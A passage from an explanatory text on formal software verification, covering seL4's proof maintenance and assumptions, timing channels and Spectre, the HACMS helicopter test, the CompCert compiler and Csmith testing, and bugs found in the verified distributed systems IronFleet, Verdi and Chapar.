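De Millo and his colleagues had predicted that constant changes to real systems would keep invalidating their proofs. This happens on seL4, and the effort needed to repair the proof depends less on how much code changes than on how many invariants the change affects. Small optimisations took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, and adjusting its proof took about a week. Adding interrupts and separate address spaces to the first version required one and a half to two person-years of new proof work.

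The worst case was adding a new kind of capability for replying to messages. It changed less than 5% of the code, but it made the kernel create and delete capabilities at points where earlier invariants had ruled this out. Repairing the proof took a person-year, 17% of the original effort. After every change, a computer rechecks all the proofs and reports which ones have failed, so the team at least knows which ones need repair. The team no longer has to change the verified code to fix implementation mistakes, which are a common reason for changing code.

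### What the proof assumes

By 2014 the assumptions about the compiler and linker had given way to much narrower ones, but others remained:

- The processor and memory work as the model describes.
- The hand-written assembly code is right. It saves and restores a program's registers and operates parts of the hardware that C cannot reach.
- The kernel empties the processor's caches correctly and when it should. A *cache* is a small, fast store for recently used data, and stale contents can lead the processor to the wrong memory.
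- The code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines, leaves it in a proper initial state.
- For the security theorems, someone has configured the system to match the policy, and devices cannot write to memory on their own.

The assumption about hardware can fail in ordinary ways. One development board frequently produced interrupts that were impossible under the model. Anyone who believed the model would have thought code to handle them was useless. Once someone had noticed the fault, the remedy was to change the model and prove the kernel correct for the faulty board too.

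In a more recent case, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) announced a fix for a possible kernel crash on 32-bit Arm processors, the family with the longest chain of proofs. A program could ask the kernel to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use at that address. The kernel did not check for this, so the attempt would cause a fault inside the kernel. The proof assumed that this part of the hardware interface was correct, so the crash contradicts no theorem, though it would still matter to users. The Foundation, which coordinates the kernel's development, described the release as focused on validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code.

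### Timing channels and Spectre

The confidentiality theorem covers what a component can read in registers and memory, but not how long operations take, because none of the models includes time or the contents of the caches. A spying component can therefore learn a secret through a shared cache without reading any memory it is forbidden to read. It first fills the cache with its own data and waits. Another component then reads one of two memory locations, depending on a secret bit, which pushes some of the spy's data out of the cache. When the spy runs again, it times its own reads, and the slow ones reveal which location the other component used. Digital's engineers had met the same problem with shared disks.

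Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers made public in January 2018, adds a way to make the victim program access secrets that its own code would never read. A modern processor predicts the result of a test from past results, carries on before the real result is ready, and undoes the work if the prediction was wrong. Even if the echo server checks the length of each message, an attacker can send many valid messages, which train the processor to predict that the check will succeed, and then one that claims too many bytes. The processor briefly runs ahead and reads beyond the message. If the next instructions use a byte it read there to choose another address to read, they load the memory at that address into the cache. When the check fails, the processor restores the registers, but the cache keeps its new contents, and the attacker can use timing to find out which memory was loaded.

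The proofs about the echo server and seL4 remain valid. In their models, the code after a check runs only if the check succeeds, and no instruction runs and is then undone. Four years before Spectre, Klein and colleagues had written that their seL4 theorem established very little about timing channels and was not "an iron-clad statement of security". Spectre made this gap much more important, because attackers could now obtain secrets that had seemed safe behind a correct check.

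Later work has tried to close the gap in the same way that the kernel already protects memory, by stopping components from sharing. In 2019 Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser, who leads the seL4 research group, proposed *time protection*. The kernel gives each component its own section of the large caches and its own copy of the kernel code. When it switches components, it clears whatever it cannot divide, then starts the next component at a fixed time so that the delay doesn't reveal how long the clearing took. This removes the traces of a processor's guesses that a different component could measure. The processor still guesses, and leaks within a single component remain possible.

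A proof of time protection only has to show that everything that affects timing is either divided or cleared, so it needs no exact model of how long each instruction takes. In 2023 Scott Buckley, Robert Sison and colleagues formalised time protection in a way that can be linked to seL4's confidentiality proof. But the processor has to offer a way to clear all the hidden state, and common processors did not. Software developers also cannot prove that a manufacturer's list of that state is complete.

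### Which seL4 has the proof

The proofs of seL4 apply to particular configurations of the kernel, although people often call it verified without saying which version they mean. The kernel runs on several processor families and has many options, and each combination needs its own proof or an extension of an existing one. The seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*, a set of slides on the state of the proofs in 2024, reported that 18 of 32 configurations were verified. The proofs covered a single processor core, and the plan for machines with several cores was to run a separate verified kernel on each core.

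The proofs have since been extended to newer hardware. The seL4 Foundation reports that Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, after those for functional correctness and integrity. The July 2026 release came with a functional correctness proof for the "mixed-criticality" version of seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. This version is for systems in which vital and less important programs share a processor and one program must not use up another's time. The proof of this version for 64-bit Arm was still under way. Work on the mixed-criticality proofs had uncovered several of the faults that the release fixed.

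The pace of seL4's verification has depended partly on funding. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation credited a member company's gift for the framework of theorems about the kernel's roughly 500 C functions, and asked for more funds to finish the work. Heiser (2026) still considers the breadth and depth of seL4's verification unrivalled. That may well be right, but a buyer has to check that the verification covers the processor and options used in the product.

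### An unmanned helicopter under attack

A verified kernel is useful mainly because it keeps unverified programs apart. The largest public test of this came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an article by seL4's developers, describes the work on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself.

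In 2013 DARPA hired a team of professional attackers to break into the original helicopter. They gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. Its designers had built it for safety, not for security. One computer flew the aircraft, and a second, the mission computer, communicated with the ground station, handled the camera and sent commands to the flight computer. All the mission software ran as one large application on Linux, so a flaw in the camera software could expose everything else.

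Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages, because rewriting it all with proofs was not feasible. They first put the whole Linux system into a virtual machine on top of seL4, but this step alone made nothing safer. Then they split the system, putting the link to the ground station in one virtual machine, the camera-based navigation in another and the network software in its own component. Next they replaced the ground link's virtual machine with small components for communication, encryption and mission management, written in a language that rules out many memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, with any flaws it had.

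A tool used a description of the components and their connections to generate both the code that linked the components and the initial distribution of capabilities. It also generated proofs that the capabilities matched the description. These proofs matter because such a system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability can allow a connection that the description doesn't include.

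In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard, who did not touch the controls. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked it. The attackers had all the source code and documentation and could reach all external communications. The organisers had given them full administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine to simulate a successful break-in. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

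The test supports the conclusion that engineers can protect a property without verifying most of the code when that property depends only on which components can reach which others. Boeing's engineers did most of this work themselves, and few of them were specialists in proof. The result is more convincing than that of an ordinary break-in test because the attackers had such generous access. But a failed attack on one aircraft doesn't prove that no attack exists, and the developers call the connection between their theorems and the security of the whole system informal. Their proofs covered only one kind of connection between components, and the proof about the program that hands out the first capabilities applied to a precise model of the program, not to its code.

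Isolation also does not fix flaws in the trusted components. If the encryption component accepted a forged command, seL4 would deliver it to the flight computer. Anjana Rajan writes more generally, in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), that every component can behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. On the helicopter, the attackers could still send false data from the camera to the mission manager, because the camera would be useless without that channel. The mission manager checks these data before using them, but seL4's theorems do not cover how well it does so.

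## The CompCert compiler and a test of verified against unverified code

Processors run the instructions that a compiler makes from C code, and a compiler is a large program with faults of its own. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, that mistranslated a three-line function. The function stores 1 in x and 255 in y and returns whether x > y. It should return 0, for false, but the compiled version returned 1. A program would get that result if it read 255 as −1, which has the same eight bits when treated as a signed number.

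Suppose a compiler made this mistake in the echo server, which discards a message if n > len. For n = 255, the compiled check would compare −1 with len and let the message through. The source code would still contain the check, and the proof about the source code would still be valid, but the server would leak data from its memory.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), points out that compiler errors matter less for software that is only tested, because people test the compiled program and may catch the compiler's errors along with their own. A proof about source code doesn't cover errors the compiler introduces. Makers of critical software often turn off all optimisation and review the compiler's output by hand, which takes time and makes the software slower. The seL4 team checked GCC's output for one kernel, and some later projects prove theorems directly about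 machine code. Leroy and his colleagues at INRIA, a French research institute, instead proved a compiler, CompCert, correct once for every program it accepts. They released it in 2008.

### Semantic preservation

CompCert's theorem is about a program's *observable behaviour*, which means whether it ends, runs forever or "goes wrong", and what input and output it performs. A program goes wrong when it does something that has no meaning in C, such as reading outside an array. Here S is the source program, T is the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means "S can run with behaviour B".

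It would be too strict to require that S and T have exactly the same behaviours. The C standard often leaves open which part of an expression comes first, and the compiler has to choose. A compiler may also drop a division by zero if the program never uses the result, so that T runs normally where S would go wrong. The useful requirement is refinement, limited to programs that never go wrong:

S safe ⟹ for every B, if T ⇓ B then S ⇓ B

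Leroy proved it by way of a statement that runs in the other direction:

If Comp(S) = OK(T), S ⇓ B, and B is not a "going wrong" behaviour, then T ⇓ B

Here Comp(S) = OK(T) means that the compiler accepted S and produced T. This version is easier to prove because the proof can follow S step by step. It is enough because CompCert's definition of C fixes the order of evaluation, so S and T each have only one behaviour for given inputs. If S is safe, its behaviour B is not a wrong one, so T ⇓ B, and B is T's only behaviour. Any specification of observable behaviour proved for S therefore holds for T.

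A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also gives no guarantee for programs with undefined behavior, so CompCert may turn an echo server without a length check into one that leaks. It can be combined with a proof about source code only if both use the same definition of C. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Heiser giving this as a reason for not relying on CompCert for seL4. The seL4 proofs use a different logic, and he could not be certain that the two definitions of C agreed.

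### One function through three passes

In 2009 CompCert translated programs in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and the proofs chain together because a program that keeps its behaviour through each pass keeps it through all of them. Here is a small C function:

```
int f(int x, int y) {
    int k = 4;
    return (x + k) * (y + k);
}
```

The table shows, in simplified form, what three of the passes do to it. The last column lists the values that later lines still need after the second pass.

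| Line | Single operations | Constants filled in | Registers assigned | Still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k := 4 | k := 4 | do nothing | x, y |
| 2 | a := x + k | a := x + 4 | R1 := R1 + 4 | a, y |
| 3 | b := y + k | b := y + 4 | R2 := R2 + 4 | a, b |
| 4 | c := a × b | c := a × b | R1 := R1 × R2 | c |
| 5 | return c | return c | return R1 | none |

The first pass breaks the expression into single operations and puts each result in a *temporary*, one of an unlimited supply of named slots. The proof must show that the code for any expression puts the right value in its temporary and does not change any other temporary that later code reads. Without the second requirement, the code for y + k could overwrite a, and the product would be wrong even though both sums were right.

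The second pass replaces k with 4 where the compiler's analysis shows that k always equals 4. Its proof must show that any fact the analysis finds about a line is true in every run that reaches the line. These facts are invariants, like the one for the echo loop, but the compiler finds them itself, and one proof has to cover every fact it could find in any program.

*Register allocation*, the third pass, assigns temporaries to registers, the slots in which a processor computes. A processor has only a few registers, so temporaries have to share them. In the example, x, a and c share R1, and y and b share R2. As in the page allocator, the proof needs a relation between the states of the old program and the new one. It is enough that every temporary *still needed* equals its register. After line 2, for example, R1 holds a and no longer x, but no later line reads x.

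Before line 3, for example, R1 = a and R2 = y. The old program sets b to y + 4, and the new one sets R2 to R2 + 4, which is the same number. R1 does not change, so afterwards R1 = a and R2 = b. These are the two values still needed, so the relation holds again. The full proof does this for every kind of instruction.

Finding a good way to share registers is a hard search problem, and the usual search method is difficult to prove correct. CompCert leaves the search to unverified code and passes the result to a small checker that has been proved correct. If the search put both a and b in R1, the checker would find that line 4 needs both at once, and compilation would stop. The seL4 team used the same idea to check GCC's output, but their checking tool has not been proved correct.

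### Size, effort and speed

The 2009 version of CompCert came to 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq and took about three person-years. The compiler made up 14% of the lines and the definitions of the languages 10%. The other 76% were proof, which is more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. The ratio for seL4 was above twenty. One likely reason is that Leroy's team wrote the compiler in Rocq's own programming language, so the proofs could refer to it directly, while the seL4 team had to reason about C code full of pointers. A tool converts the Rocq code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, to make a compiler that people can run.

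On a small set of test programs, CompCert's code ran on average 7% slower than GCC's at GCC's first level of optimisation and 12% slower at its second, but more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. Leroy calls CompCert's compiling techniques textbook material from the early 1990s.

The proof covered only part of the path from a text file to a running program. Users still had to trust the parser that reads C, the assembler and linker that produce the final file, the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, Rocq itself, and the tools that turn the Rocq code into an executable compiler.

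### Random programs from Csmith

Yang and his colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. It builds each one from a grammar of C, using tables of probabilities to choose the next piece. Each generated program ends by printing a *checksum*, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables.

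The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums they printed. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so nobody had to know the right answer in advance. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

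This kind of vote is meaningful only if the program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of operation that make a program meaningless, and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose among several results. Csmith must avoid them all. It wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow, forces array indexes into range, and tracks what every pointer may point to. If a new piece of code could break a rule, Csmith discards it and tries another.

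The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, a younger open-source compiler. GCC's developers marked 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. These compilers already had large test suites. When the team added 10,000 random programs to GCC's suite, the share of GCC's lines that the tests ran rose by less than half a percentage point, because the existing tests already ran almost all the lines that the random programs reached.

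At least 49 of the 79 GCC bugs were in the *middle end*, the passes that optimise a program before the compiler turns it into instructions for a particular processor. The most common cause was an incorrect check of whether an optimisation was safe. LLVM, for example, simplified "x = c1 or x < c2" to "x < c2", which is correct when c1 < c2. But when c1 was 0 and c2 was −3, it compared them as unsigned numbers, which made −3 a very large number, and so it wrongly dropped the case x = 0. An attempt to prove this optimisation correct would fail, because the proof needs c1 < c2 in the ordering the program uses, and LLVM's check did not establish that.

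The team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. The first silent error was in the translation of −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the answer is always 1, but the compiled code returned 0 because it treated the comparison as unsigned. This error and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the C text for the proven passes. Two further bugs came from a gap in the description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits. The assembler rejected the resulting code, so these two bugs could not cause silent errors. The team also found a handful of crashes. It found none of the middle-end errors it had found in every other compiler, and by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which it could find no wrong code.

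### How far the comparison goes

The bug counts are a poor measure of the compilers' quality. Yang and colleagues concentrated on GCC and LLVM because their developers fixed bugs quickly, which made it easier to find more. For the commercial compilers, they stopped after a few bug reports.

CompCert also optimises less than GCC and LLVM, which leaves fewer places for bugs. This probably explains part of the result, but not all of it. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off, and TCC, a very simple compiler that hardly optimises at all, had far more bugs than either.

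The comparison within CompCert is more convincing because the same project produced both the proven and unproven parts, and both were tested with the same random programs. The tests found mistakes about signed numbers in the unproven front end, much like those in GCC and LLVM, but none in the proven passes. This is good evidence that proof removed a class of error that remained in mature compilers despite years of testing and heavy use.

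The Csmith experiment provides evidence from only one verified compiler, built by experts in proof. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the experiment did not test how CompCert handles them. Random testing also helped the unverified compilers a great deal. After the LLVM team fixed the reported bugs, version 2.8 produced wrong code in only about 0.0002% of the tests. The remaining gap between LLVM and CompCert was small for code that Csmith can generate, though LLVM was measured with the same test that had found the bugs its team fixed.

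### Errors since 2011

CompCert's developers responded to the first bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. CompCert's release history lists a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015, and verified handling of bit fields, which pack several small values into one word, in 2021.

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the errors found in CompCert by 2022. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some operations into several instructions and prints the result as text. In one case, this code printed the arguments of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. In another, a faulty test in the code for copying blocks of memory caused the compiler to silently produce wrong programs on four processor families.

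A third group did no harm but could have. For each of these expanded operations, a list in Rocq gives the registers it overwrites, and several lists were incomplete. CompCert happened not to keep any values it would need later in the registers missing from the lists. If someone had added an optimisation that did, every proof could still have gone through, and the compiler would have produced wrong code. The false axioms in the KSOS project had the same effect on its proofs.

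Errors of these kinds have continued to appear. *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017), from AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, lists a bug in which an address overflowed on Arm processors when a function used a lot of memory, much like the PowerPC bugs that Csmith had found. The company's notes for a 2022 version list a mistake in the model of how RISC-V processors convert certain floating-point values. *CompCert 3.17*, from February 2026, fixes errors in the unverified handling of `switch` statements and in some arithmetic that the compiler does in advance.

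### Aircraft and nuclear plants

CompCert's users are mainly makers of software whose failure could kill people. In March 2026 it passed qualification for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional passenger aircraft. According to the project, this was the first time developers of critical aircraft software could count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certification. AbsInt did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus, and the project calls it a huge effort.

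Even people who verify software often use ordinary compilers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool for verifying generated C code. The tool relies on Clang, LLVM's C compiler, being correct. The code's developers had tried CompCert, but at the time it did not support many of their users' processors. CompCert has since added support for several, and the tool's developers plan to look at it again.

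Framatome, which builds control systems for nuclear power stations, uses CompCert in the systems that shut a reactor down. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the process. Engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks and the signals between them, and a program turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks the C against the diagram. CompCert compiles the C only after this check.

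The generated C consists largely of calls to ready-made functions for the blocks and code that passes signals between them. Where signals enter and leave, it also contains long runs of assignments that copy small structures. CompCert optimised these copies badly because it did not expand them until its unverified last stage, in the same kind of code that had contained the silent copying error. In a separate version of CompCert, Berard and his colleagues wrote a proven pass that expands the copies and added a checked optimisation that merges neighbouring ones. On real control hardware, the functions that read in the input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. The change also replaced the complicated unverified expansion with a much simpler one.

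Framatome had not yet put the new version into its product, and it doesn't expect verified compilation to replace tests of the complete system. But its engineers run model checking and simulations on the diagrams, and those results apply to the code in the reactor only if every translation from diagram to code preserves the meaning.

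## Verified distributed systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

seL4 and CompCert each run on one machine. Large internet services run on many, partly because one machine would be too slow and partly because any machine can fail. Such a *distributed system* consists of machines that cooperate only by sending each other messages, and ideally its users can treat it as one reliable computer. In 2015 teams at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington published distributed systems with machine-checked proofs that extended to the code. Two years later, researchers searched these two projects, IronFleet and Verdi, and a third called Chapar for errors that remained despite the proofs.

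### Faults and orderings

UDP, the simplest way to send data over the internet, sends single packets that can get lost or arrive late, twice or out of order. Machines can also crash in the middle of a task and restart with only what they had saved to disk. Their clocks differ slightly, so timestamps don't reliably show which of two events on different machines came first. If a machine receives no reply, it cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one.

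A proof takes account only of the faults that its model contains. Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, in *Verdi*, describe the network as a bag of packets in flight, with a few rules for what may happen next:

- *Deliver:* take any packet from the bag and run the receiving machine's code for it, which may add new packets.
- *Duplicate:* add another copy of any packet in the bag.
- *Drop:* remove any packet from the bag.
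- *Timeout:* run the code that a machine has for waiting too long.
- *Crash* and *reboot:* stop a machine, or restart it with whatever part of its state survives.

The first rule can pick any packet, and a packet can stay in the bag for any number of steps, so the rule covers both reordering and delay. The model has no clock, so a timeout can happen at any moment. Developers choose the rules that suit their network. None of the rules covers a machine that deliberately sends false messages.

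The number of possible orderings is large even without faults. If three processes take five steps each, and each process's own steps stay in order, the steps can interleave in 15!/(5!)³ = 756,756 ways. With ten steps each, there are more than five trillion ways. If ten messages might each arrive or get lost, there are 1,024 combinations of those outcomes alone. Testers see few of these cases, and the dangerous ones often need a crash at an unlucky moment. The count doesn't matter for an invariant proof, because the proof deals with only one step at a time.

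### IronFleet's three layers

*IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, describes two systems built by the same method. IronRSL runs copies of a program on several machines so that the service survives when some of them fail. IronKV is a *key-value store*, a database that keeps each value under a name. It spreads the names over several machines for speed. The team wrote both systems in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier uses an SMT solver. The paper explains the method with a small example, a lock that machines pass to one another and only one may hold at a time.

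The specification describes the whole system as one abstract machine without a network. The lock's state is a list of the machines that have held it, in order. The list starts with one machine, and the only possible step is to add another to the end. An implementation meets the specification if every message announcing turn *n* comes from the *n*th machine in the list. A reader can easily see that no two machines ever have the same turn. IronKV's 34-line specification is a single table of names and values. IronRSL's 85-line specification requires *linearizability*, which roughly means that clients get the same answers as they would from one machine handling requests one at a time.

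The protocol layer introduces separate machines and messages, but still uses unlimited integers and ignores how messages become bytes. Each machine records whether it holds the lock and the number of its last turn. A machine that holds the lock in turn 4 may give it up by sending a transfer message for turn 5. The receiver takes the lock and announces turn 5, provided that 5 is higher than its own number. Without this comparison, which the paper's simplified version leaves out, a second copy of an old transfer message could give a machine a lock that has since been passed on. The invariant is that either exactly one machine holds the lock, or none does and exactly one transfer message is waiting to be accepted. Giving up the lock and accepting it both preserve this invariant. The refinement proof can then match accepting the lock with adding a machine to the list, and giving it up with no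 step.

These upper layers follow the style of TLA, Lamport's logic, which engineers also use to check the designs of Amazon's cloud services. The implementation layer is ordinary sequential code for one machine, and its proofs follow the style of Hoare's triples. The code uses 64-bit integers, arrays that change in place and packets of limited size, so the team had to rule out overflow and prove that a receiver decodes the bytes of a message into exactly what the sender encoded.

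### Why a machine's step can count as atomic

The protocol proof assumes that a machine receives messages, computes and sends its own messages in one indivisible step. Real machines do all this while other machines are doing the same. The team bridged the gap with a reordering argument, which computer scientists call *reduction*. Suppose the events really happen in this order:

A receives, B receives, A sends, B sends

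A's message cannot depend on what B has just received, and the message that B received cannot be the one that A sends afterwards. Swapping the two middle events therefore changes nothing that either machine could observe:

A receives, A sends, B receives, B sends

In general, a receive can move later and a send can move earlier, past other machines' events, until all the events of each machine's step are next to each other.

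This works only if every step finishes receiving before it starts sending. If A sent a question and received B's answer within the same step, B's step would have to happen in the middle of A's, and no reordering could separate them. Clock readings also restrict the order, so a step may read the clock only once, after it has finished receiving and before it sends. Dafny checks that the code follows these rules, but Hawblitzel and colleagues only sketched on paper why following them is enough, without a machine-checked proof.

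### Liveness, effort and speed

IronFleet claims the first liveness proofs for distributed systems of this complexity. For IronRSL, the theorem is that a client that keeps sending its request to all the copies eventually receives a reply. No protocol of this kind can guarantee that under arbitrary conditions, so the theorem assumes that a large enough group of machines keeps running without exhausting its memory or falling behind on incoming packets. It also assumes that messages within the group, and between it and the client, eventually start arriving within some fixed time, and that the clocks stay within some fixed error. The code doesn't have to know these limits.

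The proof is a chain of conditions in which each eventually leads to the next. If a request stays unanswered, for example, a copy that has received it eventually suspects the current leader. It then reports this to the next candidate, which takes over after hearing from enough machines. To prove one link, from condition C to condition D, the team showed that:

1. C stays true until D becomes true.
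2. A particular action, taken while C is true, makes D true.
3. The machine takes that action again and again.

To make the third point easy, the team used only actions that are always possible, such as "pass on the lock if you hold it, and otherwise do nothing". Each machine cycles through its actions, so it never stops taking any of them.

IronFleet took about 3.7 person-years, including the method and both systems. The paper reports 3.6 lines of proof per line of code, but only for the implementation layer. In total, there are 39,253 lines of proof for 5,114 lines of code, or nearly eight to one, and about a quarter of the proof lines are for liveness. The ratio is still far below seL4's, probably in part because the solver fills in many small steps. Checking all the proofs takes more than six hours on one machine, or six to eight minutes when split across many machines.

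Both systems worked the first time the team ran them, apart from unverified parts such as the test client. IronRSL's peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified system's, and IronKV's was fairly close to that of Redis, a popular key-value store. The team attributes some of the gap to verification, because every optimisation needs a proof and data that change in place are hard to reason about.

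### Verdi's transformers

In IronFleet, the developer has to deal with lost and repeated messages in each protocol. Verdi separates that work from the protocol. The developer proves a system correct under a simple network model, and a *verified system transformer* turns it into a system that tolerates more faults, with a proof that the new system is also correct.

Verdi's example is also a lock, but here a central server keeps a queue of the machines that want it. The machine at the front holds the lock. When the server receives an "unlock" message, it removes that machine and grants the lock to the next. Wilcox and colleagues proved in Rocq that two machines never hold the lock at once, assuming a network that may reorder messages but never loses or repeats them. The invariant and its proof took about 500 lines.

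The same code fails if the network repeats a message. Suppose machine A releases the lock and then acquires it again, while B waits behind it. If a second copy of A's old "unlock" arrives, the server removes A from the front of the queue and grants the lock to B while A still holds it.

The developer could add message numbers to the lock protocol, but would then need a new invariant and a new proof. One of Verdi's transformers does this for any system. It attaches a number to every outgoing message, and each machine keeps a record of the senders and numbers it has seen and ignores repeats. The accompanying theorem can be written as

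if Φ holds for every run of S on a reordering network, then Φ holds for every run of T(S) on a network that also duplicates

Here S is the original system, T(S) is the transformed one, and Φ is any property of the inputs and outputs. The proof matches each step of T(S) with a step of S, or with no step if the machine ignored a repeated message or the network duplicated one. As with CompCert, one proof covers every translated program.

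Verdi's largest transformer handles crashes by running copies of a single-machine program on several machines, which use the Raft protocol to agree on the order of requests. The paper presents the first machine-checked proof that Raft provides linearizability, and reports performance similar to that of unverified systems. Verdi's proofs cover safety but not liveness. Its trusted computing base includes the *shim*, a layer of ordinary OCaml code that sends and receives packets and stores data on disk.

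### Sixteen bugs in three systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronRSL, Verdi's Raft server and Chapar. They were from the University of Washington, as were Verdi's developers, and one of them had worked on Verdi. Chapar is a key-value store that guarantees only *causal consistency*. Clients may see changes late, but a client that can see the effect of a change can also see the change itself.

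The team spent more than eight months on the study. They read the code and specifications, and tested the servers with a tool that reordered and duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and faked errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Boundary with unverified code |
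|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

IronRSL's code recognised repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Suppose a client asks a counter running on IronRSL to add one, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. The counter should go up only once. The researchers disabled the check for repeats by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that a single "add one" could leave the counter at any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission, that their definition of linearizability did not include this requirement, and that the application could filter out repeats itself. They added a comment to the code to say so. The delivered server handled repeats correctly, but a user could easily have believed that the theorem ruled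 out double counting.

A bug in IronFleet's build tool could make it accept programs that had not been verified. The tool ran Dafny on each file and searched the output for the number of errors. If the solver crashed, Dafny could print a line reporting no errors, followed by a crash message. The tool stopped at the first line and built the program. The downloadable version of IronFleet contained a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed every time, and even a program that asserted "false" passed. A memory shortage on just one of the many machines that shared the checking could have had the same effect there. The fix was to make the tool search for the crash message first.

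Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates to each other over UDP, which can deliver a packet more than once. In the researchers' test, client A stored "NA" under a name and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read "Request" and stored "Reply" under a second name. The network then delivered another copy of A's first update to client C's server. Before applying an update, the server checked only that it had already applied everything the update depended on, which is always true of an update it has already applied. It therefore overwrote "Request" with "NA". Client C could now read B's reply but not the request that caused it, which causal consistency forbids. A proof attempted in a model with Verdi's duplication rule would have failed at this point.

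Of the 11 bugs at the boundary, five involved communication, three the disk and three the limits of memory or packet size. Nine could make a server crash or hang. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first. When Verdi's server saved a new snapshot of its data, it erased the old one first, so a crash between the two operations lost the data. One crash occurred in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each request that another machine had missed, and after about 500,000 missed requests the server ran out of stack memory. The theorem about the function was true, but it did not rule out this crash because functions in Rocq's logic do not use a stack.

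### What the count is evidence for

In eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols themselves, although they looked specifically for them. They compared this with a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of the 555 reports in their sample, 12 concerned the protocol, and each system had at least one such report.

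The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many users who report faults. Jones (2017), in a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, argues that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same resources on other techniques. The study doesn't make that comparison, so it can't show that proof is the best use of 3.7 person-years.

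It does allow a comparison within the verified systems, as the Csmith tests did for CompCert. The specifications, shims and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, yet they contained nearly all the bugs. The same people, searching over the same months, found none in the far more intricate protocol code. This is good evidence that the proofs prevented errors where they applied. A verified part can violate its specification only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or verifier that hides it.

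Only about 2% of the bug reports for the unverified systems concerned the protocol, while 230 concerned storage on a single machine and 160 concerned management tools. The verified systems had few or none of these features. Report counts don't measure how much damage a bug does, but they suggest that verifying the protocol prevents only a small share of a service's problems.

Developers can, however, move the boundary between verified and unverified code by proving more of the system. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, had no bugs at that boundary. Its team had proved that messages decode correctly and fit into a packet, two things that went wrong in Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet also did not recover data from disk, so it could not have had Verdi's disk bugs. For the parts that remain unverified, Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13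 of the 16 bugs. One of its tools deliberately damages the code and reports when the damaged version still passes verification, which reveals a gap in the specification.

### Verified systems since the study

Because so many of the bugs involved communication, the researchers had called for verified communication libraries. *Verifying Reliable Network Components in a Distributed Separation Logic* (2023) describes one that runs on top of UDP. Its code for handling acknowledgements and resending lost packets has its own proof.

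*Grove* (Sharma, Jung and colleagues, also 2023) extended proofs to several features the earlier systems lacked. Its main example is vKV, a key-value store written in the programming language Go. Each server runs many threads at once, recovers its data from disk after a crash, and keeps working while an operator replaces machines. None of the three systems in the 2017 study used more than one thread.

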